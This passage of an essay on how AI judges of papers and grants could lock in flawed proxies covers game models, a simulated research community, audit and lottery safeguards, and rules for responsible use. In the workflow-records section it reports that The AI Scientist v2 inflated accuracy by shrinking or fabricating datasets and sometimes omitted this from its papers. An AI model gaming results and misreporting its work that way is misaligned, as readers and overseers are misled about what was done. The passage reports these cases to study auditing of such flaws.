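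With these numbers, and with both groups adjusting at the same speed, the boundary between the two outcomes is the straight line *x* + *y* = 1, though it is usually a curve. On that line, *D*_A is 0.5*y* − 0.2 and *D*_R is 0.2 − 0.5*y*. These are equal and opposite, so a community that starts on the line can only move along it. A community that starts below the line ends in careful review, and one that starts above it ends in quick review.

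Now suppose a community starts with 80% of authors aiming at acceptance and 70% of reviews quick, and tries one of three reforms:

| Reform | *x* afterwards | *y* afterwards | *x* + *y* | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 | Quick review |
| Moderate change among reviewers | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | Quick review |
| Large change among reviewers | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Careful review |
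| Moderate change among reviewers, small change among authors | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.95 | Careful review |

The moderate reform fails even though it more than halves the share of quick reviews, taking it below the point where exploration becomes the better choice for authors. Authors begin to switch, but most still submit acceptance-oriented papers. Careful reviewing therefore remains hard work, and reviewers return to quick signals about 2.6 times as fast as authors change. An organiser who checked early would see acceptance-oriented work declining and might declare success just before the gains disappeared. The last reform makes the same change among reviewers but succeeds because it also shifts a few authors.

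A permanent reform can also be too small. If the conference paid outside experts to assess half of all submissions carefully, researchers would still benefit from acceptance-oriented work once all the remaining reviews were quick. With these numbers, the experts would have to assess more than 60% of submissions to prevent this.

An AI judge can raise or lower the tipping point in this game. If it makes quick assessment easier and raises *γ* from −0.3 to −0.2, reviewers give up careful work once 40% of authors aim at acceptance, down from 60%. If it makes careful assessment easier, for example by rerunning a paper's code, *γ* falls and the tipping point rises.

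Liu and colleagues compare how good the two outcomes are for science by assigning a value to each kind of paper, an assumption separate from the game itself. In their main example, the conference accepts 65% of submissions under both outcomes, but the accepted work is worth 40% less under quick review, so the loss would not show up in publication counts. If they assume instead that acceptance-oriented papers are worth more than exploratory ones, quick review is the better outcome. More worryingly, careful review stops being a stable outcome in a variation where acceptance-oriented authors submit twice as many papers as the others.

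### A simulated research community

In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SUTO, a simulation of the loop between research and funding. Its 61 worlds contain more than 40,000 researchers, all simulated with the same language model, Qwen3-32B. Each year the researchers choose a topic, submit papers, review each other's work and apply for grants. Accepted papers join the literature that others can cite, and panels consider past acceptances and rejections when awarding money. Researchers who run out of money drop out. To keep the science realistic, the researchers submit real papers on their topic from an archive instead of writing their own.

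Funding became more unequal in the three largest worlds, each with 5,000 researchers. Over ten years, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.04 to about 0.36, and about half of the researchers dropped out. Some of that rise was inevitable, since everyone began with nearly equal resources and luck alone would have made them less equal. But the range of research topics did not narrow. On a scale where 1 means an even spread of topics, diversity stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, and all 53 topics still had active researchers at the end.

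Jin and colleagues also compared applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. Over the next three years, the winners received no detectable extra funding. This contradicts the Dutch finding that early winners pull far ahead. In the Netherlands, however, losers also applied less often afterwards. The simulation left this out, since every applicant near the cut-off in SUTO applied again.

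Reviewers accepted 48.0% of the papers closest to their authors' recent work and only 21.8% of the most distant ones, but the accepted distant papers received about twice as many citations. A judge retrained on the citations of accepted papers would learn this pattern and might score distant work higher. This correction only works if some distant papers are accepted, and work on the low-resource language in the earlier example never was.

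SUTO is evidence against the idea that any closed loop of AI reviewing and funding soon narrows research. It is weaker evidence about proxy lock-in because it leaves out most of the ways lock-in could happen. Nobody retrains the model on the outcomes, authors can't rewrite their papers to get better reviews from it, and every world uses the same judge, so there is no variety of judges to compare it with. The list of topics is also fixed, so the simulation can't show whether a community would fail to open up a new one.

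### Reasons for doubt

The game and the truth-coupling model both assume how strong the feedback is. Liu and colleagues' own variations show that the trap can easily disappear, since both communities they tested recover if acceptance-oriented papers are no harder to review than others. One experiment gives some reason to expect weak feedback. Liu and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues randomly assigned stricter and looser rules on reviewers' use of AI at ICML 2026, and found almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. But 22.5% of respondents under the strict rules admitted using AI anyway, which made the comparison less clear, and the experiment tested AI as an aid to human reviewers, not as a replacement for them. Both models are still useful for identifying what to measure.

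Human review also has feedback loops. Lu and colleagues simulated a common rule that requires people who submit more papers to review more. Five of their 100 scientists submit about 20 papers each per round, while the others submit about two. Without the rule, those five do about 5% of the reviewing. With the rule at a medium setting, they do about 31%, and the accepted papers cluster around their tastes. Lu and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a forecast. An AI judge should therefore be compared with real committees, and it could weaken some loops. The AI reviewers in SUTO gave scores 0.055 to 0.077 points higher on a five-point scale when they saw an author's name and institution, but a funder can hide both.

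An AI judge may still compare poorly with human reviewers. If one judge replaces every reviewer, a single set of preferences determines all the scores, a more extreme case than any in Lu and colleagues' simulation. Human reviewers also seem to have dropped their preference for long words without anyone retraining them. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, cited by Liu and colleagues, Machado found that people were more likely to select the proposals that human raters considered more novel, while GPT-4o was not.

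Funders can retrain a judge much faster than a profession can change its habits, which helps if the new labels come from outside the loop. Retraining on recent human scores would probably have removed the preference for long words. But a developer who used all the ICLR 2026 reviews, including the AI-written ones, might train the preference back in. In the example of confident and cautious proposals, more frequent retraining would only make the system reach the stable point sooner. Speed also has mixed effects in the author-reviewer game. When Liu and colleagues made reviewers adapt four times as fast as authors, 642 of 1,681 starting points led to careful review, compared with 532 at equal speeds. But communities where acceptance-oriented work was already common tended to get worse faster.

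Failed replications, failed drug trials and the abandonment of methods that don't work offer the most hope against lock-in, but they can correct a judge only if they reach its training data. Citation counts reflect little of this evidence, since they fall only slightly after a psychology paper fails to replicate. Under the rules that Tong and colleagues used to train Scientific Judge, a paper that failed to replicate and was left with 86 citations would still count as better than a sound one with 60. A developer would have to add the replication result as a separate label.

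Delayed outcomes also correct only one kind of mistake. They can expose a bad project that the funder supported, but a good project that it rejected produces no results to replicate. Over time, a judge that learned from failures would support fewer bad projects but could go on rejecting good ones indefinitely.

### Signs that a proxy is locking in

Each route should leave traces that a funder or conference could look for, though every trace has an innocent explanation too.

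| Measurement | Sign of lock-in | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks of a random sample of funded projects each year | Scores rise but the share that passes doesn't | Applicants explain equally good work more clearly |
| Overlap between different funders' rejections | Far more proposals fail everywhere than under human panels | The rejected proposals are weak |
| The judge's weight on one surface feature, compared with that of independent readers | The judge still rewards a feature that readers have stopped rewarding | The readers are following a fashion |
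| Spread of topics among applicants and winners | It narrows faster than in similar programmes without an AI judge | The field has found a better approach |
| Results of projects funded despite low scores | They do as well as the others, but the next judge still ranks their kind low | Too few projects to rule out chance |

The first and last rows are the most informative, because they compare the score with something the judge didn't produce. Narrowing of topics is the easiest to measure, but it is also the hardest to interpret because computer science was already narrowing before AI judges came into use. To attribute the narrowing to a judge, researchers would need to compare similar programmes that adopted one at different times and find that topics narrowed after each adoption.

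Some results would count against lock-in. You et al. say their model would be wrong or incomplete if a field's scores kept tracking merit while the field produced far more claims than it could check. Testing the author-reviewer game would require measuring its two feedback strengths, *κ* and *β*. To estimate *κ*, researchers could randomly assign reviewers different workloads and see whether the busier ones check less. To estimate *β*, they could send matched exploratory and acceptance-oriented papers through careful and quick review and compare the acceptance rates. If either strength were close to zero, the trap in the model would disappear.

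A funder can also use its own archive to measure how hard its judge would be to replace. To train or test a new judge fairly, the funder needs proposals that people assessed without seeing the old judge's scores, including some that the old judge would have rejected. It can count how many of these proposals it adds each year. If the number falls to zero, the existing examples will grow old, and the funder eventually won't be able to tell whether a new judge that disagrees with the old one is better or worse.

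## Safeguards against proxy lock-in

Nobody has shown that any safeguard prevents proxy lock-in, because showing this would require years of decisions made with AI judges. But each proposed safeguard addresses particular premises of the argument, and researchers have tested parts of some proposals.

| Safeguard | Premise it attacks | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check the work instead of how it reads | Judges learn proxies and reward surface features | An audit of AI-written papers |
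| State which decision each signal may affect | Judges learn proxies; people optimise scores | One worked calculation, no trial |
| Fund or review some low-scored proposals at random | Selected work shapes later standards and data | Studies of rejected papers and of grants below the funding line |
| Hold back some outcomes, use different judges | Feedback, and the difficulty of reversing it | None from funders |
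| Rules for responsible use | People optimise scores; the result is hard to reverse | None for AI scores |
| Bar AI from judging merit | All five, as far as AI judges are concerned | None on lock-in |

### Integrity and value

Hullman separates two jobs that developers of AI reviewers tend to treat as one. The first, which she calls integrity filtering, checks that work is genuine: the code produces the reported numbers, the cited papers exist and the text isn't plagiarised. The second, epistemic filtering, ranks work by scientific value using signals that a machine can detect. Hullman thinks current AI is well suited to integrity filtering. She examined 23 recent papers that linked machine-detectable signals to research quality, and objects that researchers in this literature often show that a machine can detect a signal, then claim without argument that the signal marks good science.

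The first premise doesn't apply to an integrity check, because the result doesn't depend on what reviewers used to like. If a paper reports an average of 4.2 and its own code gives 3.1, something is wrong whatever the field thinks of the topic. But passing such a check is a low bar, so a funder can't use it to rank 1,000 proposals.

Replicability seems to be a stricter standard than citations because it is closer to soundness, but Hullman argues that it is also a proxy. A real effect can fail to replicate because the new study is too small and has, say, only a 50% chance of detecting it. A false finding can also replicate reliably when every repetition shares the same fault. For example, a model trained on the test questions will beat its rivals each time somebody reruns the test.

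She has a similar objection to robustness, measured as the share of defensible analyses in which a result survives. That share is not the probability that the result is true, because people chose the analyses rather than sampling them at random. Suppose 80 of 100 analyses leave out the same important control variable. A false claim could survive in those 80 and fail only in the 20 that include it.

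Hullman calls on developers to state what each signal measures, which decision it may affect, under what assumptions it helps and how reviewers might misread it. In her example, a claim that a new technique beats older ones may go to an expert if its robustness is low. One risk she lists is that authors will then avoid techniques whose gains are uneven at first, and she suggests that such a filter might have discouraged early work on language models.

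She also shows how to calculate a signal's value for a decision, which is zero if the best choice would be the same whatever the signal showed. Using a model fitted to psychology studies, she found that a replication result and statistical significance both helped to identify effects that were large relative to the noise, but neither helped to decide whether the reported direction of an effect was correct. So a funder needs to assess a signal separately for each kind of decision.

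These statements are easy to write, but a funder can publish an excellent one and still ignore it when 1,000 proposals arrive. Hullman doesn't think leaving the final decision to people solves this, because people short of time rely too heavily on whatever a system flags.

### Verification first

You et al. want AI to do the laborious checking that reviewers skip, rather than predict their scores. It would link each claim in a paper to its evidence, run the code to catch common faults, repeat experiments with different random starting points, and look for conditions where a result fails to hold. People would then weigh evidence they could inspect.

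Their example is a paper that reports a 0.5-point gain on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. An AI trained to imitate reviewers might praise the novelty and complain about a missing citation. An AI built for verification would rerun the training many times. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, reporting the best of five runs adds an average of 0.47 points to the reported accuracy, even when the method is no better than the old one.

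Under one proposal, authors would name one main claim and say how to check it. A first stage would establish whether that claim is tied to code, data or a proof, and only papers that passed would get experts' full attention. This would save time in machine learning. In history or theory-building, where there may be nothing to run, the requirement could become another surface feature, and authors might attach unnecessary artefacts to meet it.

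You et al. also propose random audits after acceptance, and argue that even a low audit rate would discourage fragile results. Whether it would depends on the penalty. If 2% of accepted papers are audited and an audit always exposes a fragile result, an author who cares only about rewards will still submit fragile results unless the penalty for being caught is more than 50 times as large as the benefit of acceptance. But You et al. want audits to be corrective, not punitive, with the results published as additions to the paper. Damage to an author's reputation might be a large enough penalty, but they have no data on this.

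In the author-reviewer game of Liu and colleagues, audits carry no penalty beyond rejection, so they have to be far more common to change what authors do. In the main illustrative example, they have to cover over 75% of submissions. A venue considering a 2% audit should at least decide what happens to a paper that fails.

### What workflow records reveal

The best evidence for checking the work itself comes from research that AI systems carried out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that take a project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen it before. In one experiment they secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so no legitimate method should score much above 80% or 70%, respectively.

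One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported accuracy above 97% in four of 20 runs. It got these results by cutting down the dataset or making up a new one, not by training on the test data. Its papers sometimes didn't mention this, so a reader would have seen only an excellent result.

Luo and colleagues then tested how well a language model could detect four flaws: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting whichever experiment happened to do best on the test. They assembled 200 projects for each flaw, half with it and half without, and planted flaws where too few had arisen naturally.

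| What the auditor saw | Accuracy | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 version of the audit with somewhat higher figures, 53.7% with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with workflow records. In both versions, most of the evidence of the flaws was missing from the paper, so an auditor that was better at reading papers would not have helped much.

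Even with full records, the auditor is not yet accurate enough to reject papers. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a given flaw, it would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900. Fewer than one in four flags would be right, though this is still more than twice as good as choosing papers at random for a person to examine. The model was a small one from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

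Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research. An AI system can record every step automatically, while a human team would have to change how it works and might leave out its failures. The requirement would also help our funder less than it would help a journal, because a proposal describes work not yet done. The funder could audit an applicant's earlier papers, but it would then be judging track records, which favour people who have already had grants.

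### Correct but unimportant

Mathematics shows how far verification can go. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed such a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The first premise therefore fails for correctness, as noted at the start. People mainly still have to check whether the formal statement means what the authors say it means.

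The checker would also accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, and it would treat that school exercise the same way as the theorem that took mathematicians more than a century to prove. You et al. therefore define value in mathematics as both correctness and conceptual novelty, of which a checker can establish only correctness.

A funder that rewarded the number of verified theorems would be using a measure even easier to game than Australia's publication counts, since a machine can produce endless theorems that are true but trivial. Verification removes false work, but somebody must still choose among what is left, and the criteria for that choice can lock in like any others.

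### Funding 5% at random

Verification can't tell a funder about projects that never happened. For that it has to support some proposals its judge would have rejected.

Suppose our funder gives 38 of its 40 grants to the top-ranked proposals and draws the other two, 5% of the total, at random from the remaining 962. If the judge's scores correlate with merit at 0.5 and both follow bell curves, the average merit of the 40 winners falls from 1.08 to 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The funder loses about 4% of what it gains by using the judge instead of choosing all 40 at random. That percentage is the same for any positive correlation, because the gain and the loss are both proportional to the correlation.

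Funding a few projects at random sacrifices little, but it also provides little information. After ten years the funder has 20 random projects to compare with 380 chosen ones. Suppose half of the chosen projects and 30% of the random ones pass an independent check of their results. The margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 21 points, so ten years of data would not quite establish that the judge was useful. Ten similar funders that pooled their data would have 200 random projects and a margin of about 7 points.

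Blind spots are harder to find. If the judge undervalues a kind of work that makes up 5% of proposals, 20 random grants will include one such project on average and have a 36% chance of including none. A funder that suspects a particular blind spot, such as research on languages with few speakers, should draw some of its random grants from proposals of that kind.

Reviewing a random sample of rejected proposals costs less than funding one. Our funder drops 300 proposals before anyone reads them. If it sent 15 of those to three reviewers each, it would add 45 reviews to the existing 2,100, or about 2%. By the earlier estimate for a weak filter, about 15 of the 300 would have been in the reviewers' top tenth, so annual samples should turn up about four such proposals over five years. CRANE's promised second look at its AI rejections is a one-off version of this test. Such a test can show that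 people disagree with the AI judge, but not which of them is right.

There is some evidence from conference papers on how much is lost by selecting at random. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, took 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected and asked which ones the conference should have added if it had room for 10% more. Papers chosen by the reviewers' average score ended up 6.6 citation percentile points higher than papers drawn at random (95% interval 4.1 to 8.7), so the scores still predicted citations among rejected papers. However, the comparison uses citations as the outcome, and Wang could trace them for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

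Wang describes what happened when an economic stimulus law gave one of the US National Institutes of Health extra money for grants. The institute funded 165 projects that had missed the usual cut-off, and their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 projects above it. The institute didn't choose the 165 at random, and the finding doesn't prove that the two groups were equal, but it suggests that funding projects a little below the cut-off sacrifices little impact per dollar.

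Some funders try to support unusual work with a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer push through a proposal that the others would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used one since 2017. Wang simulated this by ranking rejected papers by how much higher the most enthusiastic reviewer scored them than the others did, and the top-ranked papers did about as well as a random draw. This is discouraging for golden tickets, but a reviewer who has only one may use it for reasons the scores don't reflect, and an average doesn't show whether the method finds more of the rare great successes.

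### Lotteries near the funding line

Several funders already choose some proposals by lottery, though mostly to settle close calls rather than to test their judges. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand, among others, draw at random from all proposals above a quality threshold. Such a draw can reject a proposal that is clearly better than one of the winners. The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids most of that problem by randomising only among proposals too close to the funding line to separate. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) explains that the foundation keeps these groups small because lotteries are controversial.

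A threshold also creates a new cliff. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found with real review data that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs. An applicant who polished a proposal just enough to enter the lottery would gain a lot. They propose a rule in which the chance rises steadily with the score:

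*p* = *wu* + *b*, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1.

Here *u* is the proposal's score, *w* sets how steeply the chance of funding rises with the score, and the funder picks *b* so that the chances add up to the number of grants. For example, if four proposals score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, there are two grants, and *w* = 2, then *b* is −0.6 and the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A small change in a proposal's score can't cause a large jump in its chance. If the second proposal's score rises to 0.45, *b* becomes −0.65 and its chance rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

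A lottery near the funding line also gives developers a cleaner estimate of how many citations a grant itself adds, because winners and losers differ only by luck. Developers need to subtract those citations before retraining a judge. But the lottery doesn't help proposals that the judge always ranks at the bottom.

Funders have reported more about how lotteries are received than about the research they produce. Wang recounts that applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured randomisation by about two to one. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites a British Academy report that winners and their institutions were more diverse after the first year of its trial. That could come from the lottery or from a change in who applied. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) argued from theory that lotteries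 would waste less of applicants' effort, but stated that no empirical comparison was known at the time. The saving would shrink if an AI judge decided who entered the draw, since applicants would then polish their proposals for the judge.

Winning a draw also does little for researchers who must first build a dataset. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants for worthwhile questions that can't yet support a competitive proposal, judged by how much uncertainty the grants would resolve. They present this partly as a reply to Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who want funders to respond to AI-written applications by giving more weight to investigators and their track records. Preparation grants would let more people build a track record, but funders could support fewer full projects. Trattner and LaRosa cite no trial of such grants.

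### Held-back outcomes and different judges

Projects funded at random are a useful test only if the judge hasn't been trained on them. A funder could train the judge on citations and reviewers' scores, and set aside replications, use by hospitals or companies, and experts' assessments ten years later. If the judge got better at predicting citations and scores but not the outcomes set aside, it would be improving only at predicting the proxy.

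Even a held-back test becomes less reliable if developers keep consulting it. Suppose they build 20 judges, each truly right on 80% of pairs, and keep whichever does best on 100 held-back pairs. If the judges' errors are independent, luck will raise the winner's score to about 87%. Luo and colleagues found The AI Scientist v2 making the same mistake. They swapped the test results of five experiments so that the worst one in training looked best on the test. The system then selected that experiment 49% of the time, whereas it had never done so before the swap. A funder can guard against this by having someone outside the development team hold the data and answer only a few queries a year. But the judge then can't learn from some of the best evidence available.

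Using several judges helps only as far as their mistakes differ. If one judge wrongly rejects 20% of unusual but excellent proposals and a second repeats nine in ten of those rejections, both will reject 18% of such proposals. If the second repeats only a quarter of them, both will reject 5%. Liu and colleagues say that AI agents with a shared model or shared training data should not count as independent confirmation. The mistakes of a judge trained on replications and one trained on long-term use would probably differ more than those of general models from two suppliers.

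The funder could go further and assign each proposal to one of two judges at random. If one judge's winners did better on the held-back outcomes, the funder would have evidence for keeping that judge. Running a second model is cheap compared with a panel. The main drawbacks are that the funder would have to explain to applicants why they got one judge and not the other, and would knowingly be using a judge that may turn out to be worse. No funder has reported such a trial.

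### Rules for responsible use

Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, concludes that all ten principles of the Leiden Manifesto still apply to AI scores, though some need a new form. Keeping the process open now means naming the exact model and version and publishing the prompt and the method for combining scores. Letting people check the analysis means giving them enough to reproduce their own score, including the random seed, a number that makes the model's output repeatable. Regular scrutiny means testing again whenever a new model appears.

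ChatGPT gives higher average scores to some fields and countries and to articles with longer abstracts. Thelwall doesn't know how much of this reflects real differences in quality. To reduce bias, he suggests comparing scores only after adjusting for field. He also thinks model scores have an advantage over citations, because a funder can tell a model to value locally relevant research. A small study suggests that this can work.

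Like la Caixa's plan to publish its filter, this openness would also help applicants tune their drafts. Thelwall isn't sure tuning will work, since models keep changing and journal reviewers may reject exaggerated papers, but the rewriting experiments suggest it sometimes does. A funder could preserve most of the accountability by publishing everything after its decisions and changing the judge before the next call.

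Thelwall adds two principles. Evaluators must have the legal right to put a text into an AI system, which some publishers forbid, and they must weigh the cost of a method against the importance of the decision. For example, by his figures, the REF cost £471 million, including £24 million for expert review, and directs about £15 billion. Replacing every assessor with a free AI judge would therefore save about 5% of the cost, unless universities also spent less on preparing their submissions.

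Principles are useful only if they change decisions. Italy followed some of the Leiden advice, but researchers still adapted their behaviour to the metrics. Nobody has yet compared funders that apply Thelwall's version with funders that don't.

### Barring AI from judging merit

The European Research Council already bars its reviewers from asking AI for a judgement of merit. Critics of AI review cite confidentiality, hidden bias and the risk that review will become a formality. Lock-in seems to me a stronger argument than any of these, because adopting an AI judge too early is harder to undo than adopting one too late. A funder that waits five years can still adopt a judge and will have five more years of human assessments to test it on, while one that adopts too early may no longer have any assessments the judge didn't influence.

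You and colleagues call abstinence "a strategy for certain defeat", since AI will keep multiplying the claims that a fixed number of reviewers must check. That follows only if the funder cannot control the number of submissions. UKRI plans to limit applications to some calls and to have applicants review one another, which would ease the load without an AI judge. But limits shut out some good proposals unread, and applicants who review their rivals have a reason to mark them down.

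A ban would also keep the faults of human review. Panels can entrench a proxy just as machines can, although their mistakes vary more. Wang cites a study of Australian grants in which 59% of the 620 winners would have lost under some other draws of reviewers, and only 9% of all applications won under every draw. A review of 105 studies, also cited by Wang, concluded that grant review predicts later performance weakly at best and that its clearest documented effect is a bias against innovative work.

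A ban on AI in review is also hard to enforce, because some reviewers will use it anyway and the funder can neither see nor test what they use. A narrower rule would forbid scores and rankings but allow the integrity checks that Hullman describes. The funder would run these checks on every proposal and show applicants the results. Even then, checks can be hard to separate from scientific judgements in practice. "The sample size in the budget doesn't match the one in the methods" is plainly a check, but "the sample is too small to answer the question" is already a judgement about the science.
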